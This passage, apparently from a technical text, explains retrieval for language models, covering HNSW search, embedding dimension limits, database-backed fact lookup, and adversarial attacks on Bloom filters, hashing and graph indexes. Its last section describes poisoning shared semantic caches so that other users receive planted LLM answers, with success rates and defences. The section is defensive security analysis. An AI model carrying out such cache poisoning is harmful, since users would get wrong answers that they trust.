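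This pipeline is retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved content at the model's input. Two other well-known designs add it elsewhere. kNN-LM, from 2020, adds it at the output. It saves the hidden state at every position in a collection of text, along with the token that came next. During generation, kNN-LM finds the saved states closest to the model's current one and blends their next tokens into the model's probabilities. RETRO, from 2022, adds retrieved text in the middle of the model through extra attention layers. Retrieval-augmented generation has probably become the usual choice because it works with any model that accepts text, including models a company can only rent.

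### Searching a graph of vectors

Comparing the question's vector with every stored vector always finds the closest ones, but with a billion passages it takes a billion comparisons per question. Large systems therefore normally use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which checks only a small part of the collection.

A popular index for this is HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world. It is a graph that links each vector to a few others near it. The bottom layer contains every vector, the next layer a random selection of them, the one above a smaller selection, and so on up to a handful at the top. Because the upper layers are sparse, their links cover long distances. A search works as follows:

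1. It starts from a fixed vector in the top layer.
2. It compares the query with that vector's neighbours and moves to the closest. It repeats this until no neighbour is closer to the query than the current vector.
3. It goes down to the same vector in the next layer and continues from there.
4. In the bottom layer, it keeps a shortlist of the closest vectors found so far. It takes the closest vector whose neighbours it hasn't checked, checks them, and adds any that are close enough to the shortlist.
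5. When no unchecked vector is close enough to improve the shortlist, it stops and returns the best *k*.

A longer shortlist helps because the best route sometimes begins with a worse step. Suppose a search of the bottom layer starts at A, at distance 9 from the query. A has links to B, at distance 6, and C, at distance 7. B has no links to new points, but C has a link to X, at distance 1. With a shortlist of one, the search moves to B, finds nothing closer and returns B. With a shortlist of two, it also keeps C, checks C's neighbours and finds X.

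A longer shortlist finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes more time. Unlike locality-sensitive hashing, HNSW has no general guarantee that it will find a close vector for a given query.

### Two kinds of miss

In the example above, the index missed the nearest vector. A search can also fail after finding the nearest vector, if that vector's passage doesn't answer the question.

"Recall at *k*" can measure either kind of error. For engineers testing an index, it means the share of the true *k* nearest vectors that the index returns. If an exact search would return ten passages and HNSW finds nine of them, recall at 10 is 90%. For researchers testing a whole search system, it means the share of relevant documents that appear in the first *k* results. If two passages answer a question and only one is in the top ten, recall at 10 is 50%. A system can therefore have very poor recall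 in the second sense even if its index has 99% recall in the first.

An engineer can tell the errors apart by repeating a failed search with exact comparison. If the right passage now appears, the index caused the miss, and a longer shortlist should help. If it doesn't, the problem is in the embeddings or in how the software split the documents. The remedies are then a better embedding model, a larger *k*, or a reranker, which is a slower model that processes the question together with each candidate passage.

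### Why some sets of documents never come out on top

The arrangement of the embedding vectors limits which documents can rank highest together, so better training can't fix every embedding error. Suppose five documents lie at different points on a line, in order from 1 to 5, and a search returns the two closest to the query. These two are always neighbors: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5. Five documents make ten pairs, so the search can never return the other six. For example, if only documents 1 and 5 mention taxis, no query can return both.

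Reordering the documents changes which pairs are possible, but there are still only four. On a flat surface, a good arrangement allows nine of the ten pairs. All ten require a third dimension.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a general bound. They consider *n* documents and a search that returns the top *k*, with all vectors of length one. They require every possible set of *k* documents to be the top result for some query, and each document in the set to outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

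*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*.

The proof counts queries. Any two different sets each contain a document that the other lacks, and each set's query has to score that set's document higher. The required gap in scores keeps the two queries at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere with *d* dimensions.

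With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for *k* = 2, 425 for *k* = 100 and 3,296 for *k* = 1,000. Weller and colleagues note that most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions and that the largest research embeddings have about 4,096. The bound therefore doesn't prevent a system from returning any two documents, but it rules out returning every possible set of 1,000 from a large collection.

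They also looked for the limit by experiment, adjusting the vectors directly instead of producing them with an embedding model. They adjusted the vectors until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query, then added documents until this stopped working. At 100 documents, the vectors needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is only 4. Extending the trend from these small experiments gives a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

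### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT dataset to test real embedding models. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has exactly two correct documents. All the correct documents come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

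The questions are very easy for a person, but six leading embedding models, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to reach 20% recall at 100. In a smaller version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best model had less than 60% recall at 2, and none found every answer within the top 20. Scores generally rose with the number of dimensions.

Other methods did much better. BM25 was nearly perfect. It is a keyword method that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In effect, its vectors have a dimension for every word in the vocabulary. A multi-vector model scored well above the single-vector models but was far from perfect. It keeps a separate vector for each token and matches each query token with its closest counterpart in the document. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query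 correctly.

BM25's result depends heavily on the dataset. The queries use the same words as the documents, and the researchers used BM25's failures to find and remove overlapping items when they compiled the list of likes. When they replaced items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the Qwen3 embedding model. A keyword search of the handbook would similarly miss a rule about "cabs" when an employee asks about taxis.

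### Is dimension really the problem?

Something other than a lack of dimensions must have kept the models from placing the vectors correctly on LIMIT. For 46 documents, the bound requires only 3 dimensions, and the directly adjusted vectors succeeded with 12, so a model with 4,096 has far more than it needs. Weller and colleagues accept that this points to other weaknesses in the models. Training one on similar examples raised its recall at 10 from near zero to no more than 2.8%, so unfamiliar data doesn't explain the failure either. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) treats the geometry as only an upper limit on performance. The paper's full title includes the claim that learning to encode queries can be hard even when retrieval is "geometrically easy".

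The bound also depends on the required gap between scores. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a version of Weller and colleagues' result that doesn't specify a gap. Without one, the limit nearly disappears for small sets. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) restates an old theorem about points on a particular kind of curve. The theorem implies that 2*k* dimensions are enough for every set of *k* documents to score highest for some query, however many documents there are, so four dimensions would be enough for every pair.

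Such an arrangement would be useless in practice. For example, if 1,000 documents are spaced evenly along the curve (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*), with each vector scaled to length one, some pairs outscore the next document by less than a hundred-millionth, which is too small a gap to register in ordinary 32-bit numbers. The four-dimensional example still shows that the experiments with freely adjusted vectors measured what the training procedure could find rather than what is geometrically possible.

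*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) argues that the best possible embeddings need a dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The bound from Weller and colleagues also grows logarithmically for a fixed *k*, so the two results need not conflict. At *k* = 2, going from 100 documents to 100 billion raises the bound from 4 dimensions to 21. The bound becomes hard to meet when users want large and arbitrary sets of documents, such as every novel from 1849 or by George Sand.

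For some search tasks, adding dimensions is also a very inefficient solution. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above the rest, whereas multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. On a benchmark based on this construction, fine-tuning substantially improved multi-vector models but barely improved single-vector ones, which is consistent with LIMIT, where training on similar examples also hardly helped.

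For ordinary searches, adding dimensions to the embeddings helps less and less. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each with several embedding sizes, up to 16 times the model's normal size. On web-search questions like those in the training data, the error fell as a power law in the number of dimensions. The fitted curve levelled off at an error of 0.128 for a BERT model with 4 million parameters and at 0.018 for one with 109 million, so longer embeddings can't make up for a weak model. The law fitted most models closely, but for the largest it explained only 53% of the variation on one of the two main test sets. On less familiar tasks, such as finding legal statutes, results were less predictable and sometimes got worse with more dimensions.

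LIMIT therefore shows that current single-vector models can fail badly on very simple questions, but nobody has shown that a lack of dimensions, the explanation its theory suggests, is the main reason. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports a similar problem outside artificial datasets, where widely used embedding models have blind spots for particular people and things. It also finds that simple classifiers can predict these blind spots, so an engineer might find them before users do.

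### Models that leave facts to a database

The usual pipeline adds search to a model that has already memorised many facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained models, called LMLMs, to look up specific facts in a database rather than memorise them.

Another language model marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", it inserted a lookup just before the date, with the entity "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the value "August 15, 1769". The database contains 54.6 million facts collected this way.

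During training, the LMLM learns to predict all of this text except the values that the lookups return. It learns when to start a lookup, what query to write, and how to continue once the value is there. Training doesn't reward it for predicting the date before the lookup returns it, and afterwards it can copy the date.

The main test was FactScore, which breaks a generated biography into separate claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. An LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. With the database switched off, the LMLM's score fell to 12.8%. The researchers raised the probability of starting a lookup during this test, so the score doesn't show how often the model would start one without that adjustment.

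A query made of an entity and a relation works well for birth dates but less well for facts that don't fit this pattern. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a vector. When the model produces a marker that opens a fact, its hidden state at that point becomes the query. The system finds the closest key in the database, inserts the stored text after the marker, and lets the model continue.

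To create matching examples for training these queries, another model writes a question that each marked fact answers. Training moves the hidden state at the fact closer to the hidden state at the end of its question, and further from the hidden states at the end of other questions in the same batch. As before, training doesn't reward the model for predicting the fact itself. The Wikipedia database contains about 240 million pieces of text. Feldman and colleagues found that forming a query takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a similar model that writes its question in words.

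Continuous queries also gave better answers. Among models with 360 million parameters trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored 46.5% on PopQA questions about obscure subjects, compared with 26.6% for a rebuilt LMLM and 16.2% for an ordinary model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models of the same size trained mainly on educational web pages. "Passages added" means that a BM25 search put four Wikipedia passages in the prompt. In T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence.

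| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA (obscure subjects) | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model, passages added | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, database off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, lookup forced | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 |
| Co-LMLM, passages added | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

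Feldman and colleagues note that Co-LMLM outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from 2025, on SimpleQA Verified. But the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge in a model's weights, and Co-LMLM had access to a database. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary model with passages added, which beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx but lost to it on the other two tests.

They also take the drop in scores without the database as evidence that training had moved knowledge out of the weights. The comparison with the ordinary model supports this for T-REx and for TriviaQA, where Co-LMLM's weights alone scored half as well as the ordinary model. On PopQA, however, the weights alone scored almost as well (17.3% against 18.9%). There the database added facts that neither model would have memorised.

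### Deleting a fact

If a fact is only in the database, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. Both teams tested this with TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors that Kwon and colleagues used for their engram method. They deleted the entries for 5% of the authors, without further training. On questions about those authors, a statistical test found no significant difference between the model's output and that of a model that had never learned about them. The models also kept their general ability, while a competing method that changes the weights reduced it.

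This is an advantage over editing weights, although the test is easier than most real deletions. The researchers knew which entries held the facts, and the invented authors don't appear anywhere else. A real fact may appear in many Wikipedia articles, so the database could hold dozens of copies in different words. Co-LMLM's weights may also hold a copy, since the model still completed a third of the T-REx sentences without its database. A statistical test on 200 questions could also miss a small difference.

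### Can the system tell that a fact is missing?

Unlike a model's weights, a database with exact keys can show that a fact is missing, because the lookup returns nothing. Zhao and colleagues' system gives a similar signal by returning "unknown" when no entry is close enough to the query.

Even this system compares embeddings rather than exact keys, and it accepts the best match if the similarity is at least 0.6. A lookup for a missing fact therefore returns "unknown" only if no other entry in the database is similar enough. In one of the paper's sample biographies, the model looked up the year the footballer Ko Itakura joined his club, and the database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale". The database probably had an entry for the club but none for the year.

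The model then wrote that he joined in 2013. A smaller LMLM gave the year as 2015, so at least one was wrong. The user sees a definite year and no sign that the lookup failed. Zhao and colleagues argue that such errors are easy to trace. That is true for anyone who checks the log, which shows a request for a year next to the name of a club.

Allowing only queries that match entries in the database prevents badly formed queries, but when a fact is missing, the model has to select some other entry instead. In one test, this restriction lowered FactScore from 31.9% to 23.5%.

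With continuous queries, a missing fact is harder to detect. Co-LMLM's query is a list of numbers, so the log doesn't show what the model was looking for. An engineer can read the returned text and trace it to its source, but a result such as "1997" could answer many different questions. In Feldman and colleagues' factual tests, the system rejected matches with a similarity below 0.7 and let the model answer from its weights. They chose this so that the model could still answer questions the database doesn't cover, but it also means that after a failed lookup the model guesses as an ordinary language model would.

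So similarity search loses the guarantee that a missing fact produces an empty result. It gives a score instead, and whether a missing fact's score falls below the threshold depends on what else is in the database. Developers could still show users this score, or have the model decline to answer when it is low, but they would first need to know how often missing facts score above the threshold. They could measure this by deleting entries and recording the similarity of the best remaining match, but neither paper's main text reports such a test.

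A larger database makes a false match more likely, because it contains more near neighbours. Feldman and colleagues expanded theirs from 240 million to 2.2 billion entries, and predictions on simple Wikipedia articles got only slightly worse. That is encouraging for facts in the database, but the test didn't cover facts missing from it.

### When the right passage arrives

A model can also fail after a successful search by ignoring or misusing the passage. Zhao and colleagues gave a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model four Wikipedia passages with each prompt. Its T-REx score rose from 28.4% to 75.8%, but its FactScore, which rates the biographies it writes, rose only from 15.2% to 20.1%. The T-REx sentences often appear word for word in Wikipedia, so the model could copy the answer. Writing a biography requires selecting and combining facts, and the researchers observed that small models often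 struggled to use the passages and could be distracted by irrelevant ones.

Feldman and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the model reading the passages. They gave the same passages to two models of the same size, one trained on far more text than the other. The model trained on more text scored 52.2% on TriviaQA with the passages and 25.4% without them, while the other scored 42.5% and 18.6%. Since both received the same passages, the difference in their scores with passages must come from how well each model used them and what it already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score on the small version of LIMIT shows that a much stronger model can use dozens of short documents without error, at least when the people in them are invented and nothing in its weights contradicts the text.

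When the text and the weights disagree, the model's answer may follow either. In Hernandez and colleagues' tests, for example, misleading prompts nearly always kept GPT-J from giving the true answer. A model should follow a passage that corrects an outdated fact, but not one that is false or that someone has tampered with.

Training a model to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them should reduce such conflicts, since the weights then hold fewer answers that could contradict the database. The deletion tests don't measure this, because a deleted entry can't conflict with the weights. A direct test would be to change an entry to a false value and count how often the model gives that value as its answer.

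A model can also answer from its weights without searching. When Feldman and colleagues forced Co-LMLM to make a lookup before answering, its score rose from 21.7% to 27.6% on SimpleQA Verified and from 36.9% to 43.3% on TriviaQA. The database and the model's ability to form queries were the same in both cases, so for some questions the model could have retrieved the right answer but didn't look it up.

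## Do lookup guarantees survive an adversary who chooses the queries?

The questions in those tests came from people who weren't trying to make the search fail. Many randomised lookups that work well for ordinary users offer no guarantee against an adversary who deliberately looks for queries that fail.

A fixed-query guarantee has this form:

for every query *x*, P(the structure answers *x* wrongly) ≤ δ

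The probability is over the random choices that software makes when it builds the structure, such as which hash functions to use. The query comes first and the random choices afterwards. A guarantee for every query at once is much stronger:

P(there is any query that the structure answers wrongly) ≤ δ

Suppose there are a billion possible queries and δ is 1%. The first guarantee allows a structure to answer 10 million of them wrongly on average. Any particular query is unlikely to be one of these, but every structure may still answer some queries wrongly.

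If each query has at most a δ chance of a wrong answer, and someone writes down all *Q* queries in advance, the chance of getting any wrong answer is at most *Q*δ. This bound requires the queries to be independent of the structure's random choices. Answers depend on those choices, so the bound no longer applies when someone uses earlier answers to choose later queries. The structure also makes its choices only once, so whatever an adversary learns about them stays useful.

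Queries can depend on earlier answers even without an adversary, as when an agent searches, reads the result and searches again. A proof for queries fixed in advance doesn't strictly cover such an agent, although the agent is much less likely than an adversary to run into the errors.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item belongs to a set. It starts as a row of bits, all 0. To add an item, the filter applies several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, it computes the positions in the same way and returns "yes" only if all the bits there are 1. It therefore never misses a stored item, but it sometimes returns "yes" for an item outside the set, called a false positive, because other items have set the same bits.

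Accepting some false positives saves a lot of memory. For *n* items and a false-positive rate of ε, the theoretical minimum is about *n* log₂(1/ε) bits. At a 1% rate, this is 6.6 bits per item regardless of length, so a filter for a million email addresses could in principle fit in 0.8 megabytes.

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, describe a mail system that checks each sender against a filter of approved addresses and marks the rest as spam. A spammer can test new sender addresses by emailing their own account. At a 1% error rate, the spammer needs 100 tries on average to find an address that the filter wrongly accepts. The filter gives the same answer every time, so this address keeps working until someone blocks it or rebuilds the filter. The 1% error rate therefore applies to an address chosen in advance, not to one found by testing the filter.

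In other systems, an adversary can use each false positive only once. For example, a web cache may use a Bloom filter to decide whether to look for a page on a slow disk. A false positive causes a pointless disk search, but the cache then fetches and stores the page. To keep slowing the system down, the adversary needs a steady supply of new false positives.

Naor and Yogev define security in terms of these new false positives. The adversary chooses the set and makes up to *t* queries to the filter, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers. It then has to name an item that is neither in the set nor among its queries. The filter is resilient if, even after these queries, the chance that this item is a false positive is at most ε.

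Naor and Yogev proved that, against efficient adversaries, non-trivial resilient filters exist if and only if one-way functions exist. An efficient adversary's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example. "Non-trivial" mainly rules out filters that store the exact set, which have no false positives to find. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

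If one-way functions didn't exist, an adversary could reverse any efficient computation and use this to copy the filter. It would query many random items, record the answers, and work backwards to find a set and some random choices that would have produced them. With enough answers, a filter built from that set and those choices would agree with the real one on nearly all items, so the adversary could search its copy for false positives without querying the real filter. The proof also covers filters that randomise their answers or change their internal state after each query, so making a filter unpredictable in these ways doesn't remove the need for cryptography.

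The other half of the proof gives a practical fix, which is to put each item through a pseudorandom permutation with a secret key before adding or checking it. The permutation reshuffles all possible items, and no efficient observer without the key can tell the result from a random shuffle. Each new query then behaves like a random item, whatever the adversary has learned from earlier ones.

The repair works with any Bloom filter and needs extra memory only for the key, such as 16 bytes for a 128-bit key. Naor and Yogev's version used encryption instructions built into most processors and was essentially as fast as an unprotected filter. They also designed a filter that is secure against adversaries with unlimited computing power, but its memory grows with the number of queries it has to withstand.

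Even with a secret key, a spammer can try 10,000 addresses, keep the hundred or so that the filter wrongly accepts, and reuse them. The definition doesn't count repeated false positives, so the mail system has to block these addresses or rebuild the filter with a new key.

The definition also requires the adversary to name an item every time. Naor and Oved later proposed a stricter test, called bet-or-pass, in which the adversary may decline to guess. At a 1% error rate, a correct guess earns 100 points and a wrong one loses about 1.01, so random guessing earns nothing on average. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, proved that a standard Bloom filter with keyed pseudorandom hashing fails this test in all practical cases. For example, an adversary might gain points by estimating a filter's error rate from early answers and betting only when the estimate is higher than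 average. Nearly all of that adversary's new guesses would still be wrong, so a filter can fail the test without being easy to exploit. Naor and Oved's keyed design, which uses a different kind of hash table, passes the test.

Learned Bloom filters try to save more memory by adding a trained model. The model estimates how likely each item is to be in the set and accepts items above a threshold. A smaller backup filter checks the rest. Securing only the backup filter isn't enough, because an adversary can look for items that the model wrongly accepts, for instance by slightly altering one it has already accepted.

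*Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) adds keyed functions to a design that groups items using the model and gives each group its own backup filter. If one-way functions exist, one of the paper's two constructions is secure even when the adversary chooses every query, and the other passes a version of bet-or-pass. Both proofs cover only sets that don't change after construction. The bound on the extra memory grows at the same rate as an ordinary filter's size, so security may require much more memory here than a single key would take.

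### Locality-sensitive hashing

The keyed repair works because a Bloom filter, unlike nearest-neighbour search, doesn't depend on similarity between items. Locality-sensitive hashing uses hash tables to search by similarity. The closer two items are, the more likely its hash functions are to give them the same address, so the search only has to compare the query with items that share an address with it.

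The usual guarantee is that, for any fixed query, if a stored vector lies within distance *r*, the search returns one within a larger distance *cr* with probability at least 1 − δ. If the closest stored vector is between *r* and *cr* away, the search may return a vector in that range or nothing.

For vectors of bits, a hash function can simply copy the bits at a few random positions. Suppose each vector has 1,000 bits and the search uses 30 tables. Each table forms its addresses from 20 positions, which the software picks at random (allowing repeats) when it builds the table. A stored vector differs from the query in 30 bits. One table misses this vector if it samples at least one of the 30 differences, which has probability

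1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.456

The probability that all 30 tables miss is 0.456³⁰, or about 6 in 100 billion. The search is also fast. Two unrelated random vectors differ in about 500 bits, so they share an address in a given table about one time in a million. With a million such vectors stored, the search compares the query with about 30 of them.

Someone who knows which bit positions each table samples can make the search fail every time. By flipping one sampled bit per table in the stored vector, they get a query that every table misses, using at most 30 flips. The same positions work for every stored vector, because whether a table misses depends only on where the query and the stored vector differ.

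Both results describe the same 30 tables. There are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 positions out of 1,000. On average, 6 in 100 billion of these choices defeat every table, which leaves more than 10⁴⁷ that do. An adversary needs only one of them, even though an ordinary query almost never hits one.

Adding tables can remove these failures. With 175 tables, the expected number of ways to defeat them all with 30 flips is below 0.01, so there is a more than 99% chance that no query within 30 bits of a stored vector fails, even if the adversary knows every position. This guarantee covers all such queries at once, but it requires storing and searching nearly six times as many tables.

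### Learning the tables from the answers

Most adversaries can't see which positions the tables sample. In *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) proved that an adversary who knows the stored vectors and the search's settings, but not its random choices, can learn enough from the answers to break the guarantee.

The proof requires an isolated stored vector, at least 2*cr* from every other. For queries within *cr* of it, the search can return only this vector or nothing, so the adversary learns from each answer whether any table still matches. The adversary starts with a query close to the vector and flips further bits until the search stops finding it. Every table that matched just before the last flip must sample that bit. Flipping the same bit in the original query therefore stops at least one more table from matching.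 The adversary repeats this until no table matches, while the query is still within *r* of the vector.

The number of queries grows with log(*cr*) × log(1/δ), whereas trying random queries takes on the order of 1/δ queries. In the example with 30 tables, 1/δ is about 17 billion, but its natural logarithm is 23.5. The adversary succeeds with probability at least 1/4 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of stored vectors.

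However, this theorem doesn't apply to the example or to any realistic database. It requires more than 10¹⁴ stored vectors, each with hundreds of millions of bits, and a near distance of over 900,000 bits. The attack may still work on smaller databases, because conditions in such proofs are often stricter than the attack needs, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

Kapralov and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets of up to 10,000 vectors, including images of handwritten digits and records of website visits. For most datasets, the attack reliably found a failing query only at distances much greater than *r*, where the guarantee doesn't require the search to return anything. The researchers attribute the difference between datasets partly to how isolated the points are. The experiments show that the attack can work outside the theorem's conditions, but not that it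 can easily break the guarantee on real data.

Some versions of locality-sensitive hashing never miss a near vector, and Kapralov and colleagues recommend them for sensitive uses. The guarantee comes from letting the search time vary, and an adversary might still find queries that make the search very slow.

### What robust search costs

*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, by Andoni, Haris and colleagues (2026), offers defences against a stronger adversary that has unlimited computing power, chooses all the stored vectors and picks each of *Q* queries after seeing the earlier answers. The search has to answer all *Q* correctly with high probability. It can't hide its random choices by adding a little noise to its answer, as a system that returns a number can, because it has to return an actual stored item.

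One defence is to return a vector chosen uniformly at random from all the stored vectors within distance *r* of the query. The answer then depends only on the data, the query and fresh randomness, so it reveals nothing about the hash tables. As long as the tables haven't missed any of those vectors, the adversary's next query is still independent of the tables, and the fixed-query guarantee applies again. This defence takes hardly any extra memory, but it can be slow when many vectors lie between *r* and *cr* from the query, which an adversary who chooses the data can arrange.

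A second method divides the stored vectors into segments and keeps about √*Q* independent copies of the hash tables for each segment. For every query, it searches a sample of each segment's copies and counts how many find a near vector. It adds noise to the count, a technique from differential privacy, so that the result reveals almost nothing about any one copy. It then compares the query with every vector in a segment whose noisy count is high enough. The search time no longer depends on how the data are arranged.

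The third method divides the distances between *r* and *cr* into several rings. If there is a near vector, the number of vectors can't grow by a large factor across every ring, so a fair random choice is fast in at least one of them. The method uses noisy votes to find such a ring without revealing the tables' random choices.

For vectors with few dimensions compared with √*Q*, Andoni and colleagues also give a method that, with high probability, answers every possible query correctly. Like the 175 tables in the example, it uses enough hash functions to leave no failing queries, and its memory grows by a factor of *d*, the number of dimensions.

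The table shows what their formulas give for a million vectors of 1,000 bits, a million queries and *c* = 4, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It includes a method that Feng and colleagues developed at about the same time. The numbers are useful for comparing the methods, not for predicting the size of a real system.

| Method | Vectors compared per query | Entries stored | Protection |
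|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with every vector | 1 million | 1 million | Every query |
| Ordinary locality-sensitive hashing | 7 | 7 million | Fixed queries only |
| Fair random choice | 7 to about 500,000, depending on the data | 7 million | Adaptive adversary |
| Segments with noisy votes | 1,700 | 2.9 billion | Adaptive adversary |
| Rings | 570 | 570 billion | Adaptive adversary |
| Feng and colleagues | 7 × *s* | 7 billion × *s* | Adaptive adversary |
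| Enough hash functions for every query | 7 | 7 billion | Every query |

*s* is a limit on how many stored vectors can lie within *cr* of a query. For the rings at *c* = 4, the table uses the search time given by the paper's formula, *n*^0.46, but the paper's text gives *n*^(1/3).

The noisy votes need about a thousand copies of the tables to protect against a million queries. The segment method needs about 400 times as much memory as ordinary hashing, and the ring method needs far more still to make the search three times as fast. For a collection of this size, comparing the query with every vector may well be the more practical defence. It makes no random choices that the adversary could learn.

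### Guarantees for graph indexes

Graph indexes such as HNSW may lack even a fixed-query guarantee. Indyk and Xu studied HNSW and two similar indexes, NSG and DiskANN, in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (2023). Of these, only one version of DiskANN has a proven bound.

DiskANN uses a pruning rule to choose which links to keep. For each vector *v*, it goes through the candidates from nearest to farthest. When it links *v* to a vector *u*, it drops every remaining candidate whose distance to *v* is more than α times its distance to *u*, where α is usually 2. The search can reach the dropped vectors through *u*. In the version with a guarantee, which Indyk and Xu call slow preprocessing, every other vector in the collection is a candidate.

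This rule ensures that the search keeps making progress. If the current vector is at distance *x* from the query and the nearest one is at distance *a*, the next step reaches a vector no farther away than

(*x* + *a*)/α + *a*

Suppose α is 2, *a* is 1 and the search starts at distance 100. The bound falls to 51.5 after one step, then to 27.25 and 15.1, and approaches 3. In general, the bound approaches (α + 1)/(α − 1) times the nearest distance. Indyk and Xu constructed a case where the search has to scan nearly all the vectors to do better than this limit.

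Once the software has built the graph, the bound holds for every query and every starting point, so an adaptive adversary can't break it. But the bound allows the search to return a vector three times as far from the query as the nearest one. That vector may belong to a quite different passage, so the guarantee is weak for finding answers.

It is also practical only for some data. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest distances between points. The bound on the time per step includes the factor (4α)^*d*, where *d* is now the data's effective dimension, which can be far lower than the number of coordinates in each vector. With α = 2, this factor is 64 for two effective dimensions but over a billion for ten. Building the graph in the straightforward way takes time proportional to *n*³, which is far too slow for large collections.

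The proof doesn't cover the version of DiskANN used in practice, which considers only the candidates that a quick search finds. It doesn't work for HNSW or NSG either, because their rules correspond to α = 1. Indyk and Xu built two-dimensional sets of points on which all three indexes needed search time proportional to *n* to reach reasonable accuracy. DiskANN's fast version could visit at least 10% of the points before finding any of the five nearest to the query. Indyk and Xu measured this by running the developers' own software on data designed to be difficult, and they stress that the results don't contradict the indexes' good performance on ordinary data.

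### Caches that reuse answers

A semantic cache saves money by reusing a language model's answers. It stores the embedding of each question with the answer the model gave. When the embedding of a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. For example, an employee who asks about claiming for a cab can get the answer the model wrote for a colleague who asked about a taxi.

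*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design conflicts with security. Cryptographers want a hash function's output to change completely when the input changes slightly, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same output. A semantic cache has to match similar questions, so an adversary can find a question that means something different from a user's but has an embedding close enough to match.

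A lower bound on wrong matches supports the argument. For a given stored answer, let *h* be the share of new questions that match it and *g* the share for which it would be correct. The proportion of wrong matches is at least 1 − *g*/*h*. If an answer suits 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 2.5%, at least a fifth of its uses are wrong. When *h* is smaller than *g*, the bound is negative and uninformative, so it doesn't show that every semantic cache must make errors.

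The conflict is also not quite as absolute as the comparison with cryptography suggests. The argument does not rule out a perfect cache, which would match all questions that share an answer and no others. But closeness between embeddings only approximates sameness of meaning, and adversaries can search for cases where the two differ.

In the experiments, the attacker and other users share a cache. The attacker asks the service a question, the service stores the answer, and a later user who asks a different question receives it. The attacker never edits the stored answers and doesn't know the embedding model's weights or the similarity threshold. In tests with 50 ordinary questions from a public dataset, the stronger of two attacks made users' questions match the planted entry 86.9% of the time in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, 80.6% in a cache on Amazon's Bedrock service, and 88.3%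 in one on Microsoft's Azure. Without an attack, none of the questions matched the planted entries.

The attack can work even when the attacker and the cache use different embedding models. When Zhang and colleagues prepared it on one small model and tested it on another, it succeeded 49.8% to 86.9% of the time, compared with more than 92% when both models were the same.

They tested or discussed three defences:

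- **Secret text:** The cache adds the same secret text to every question before computing its embedding. This lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked.
- **Screening:** The cache refuses to store questions that a small language model finds very improbable. Zhang and colleagues compare the scores of planted and ordinary questions, which doesn't show how many attacks would survive a particular threshold.
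- **Separate caches:** Each user can match only their own earlier questions. This prevents one user from planting an answer for another, but the cache finds fewer matches, so the service has to run the model more often and store more duplicates.

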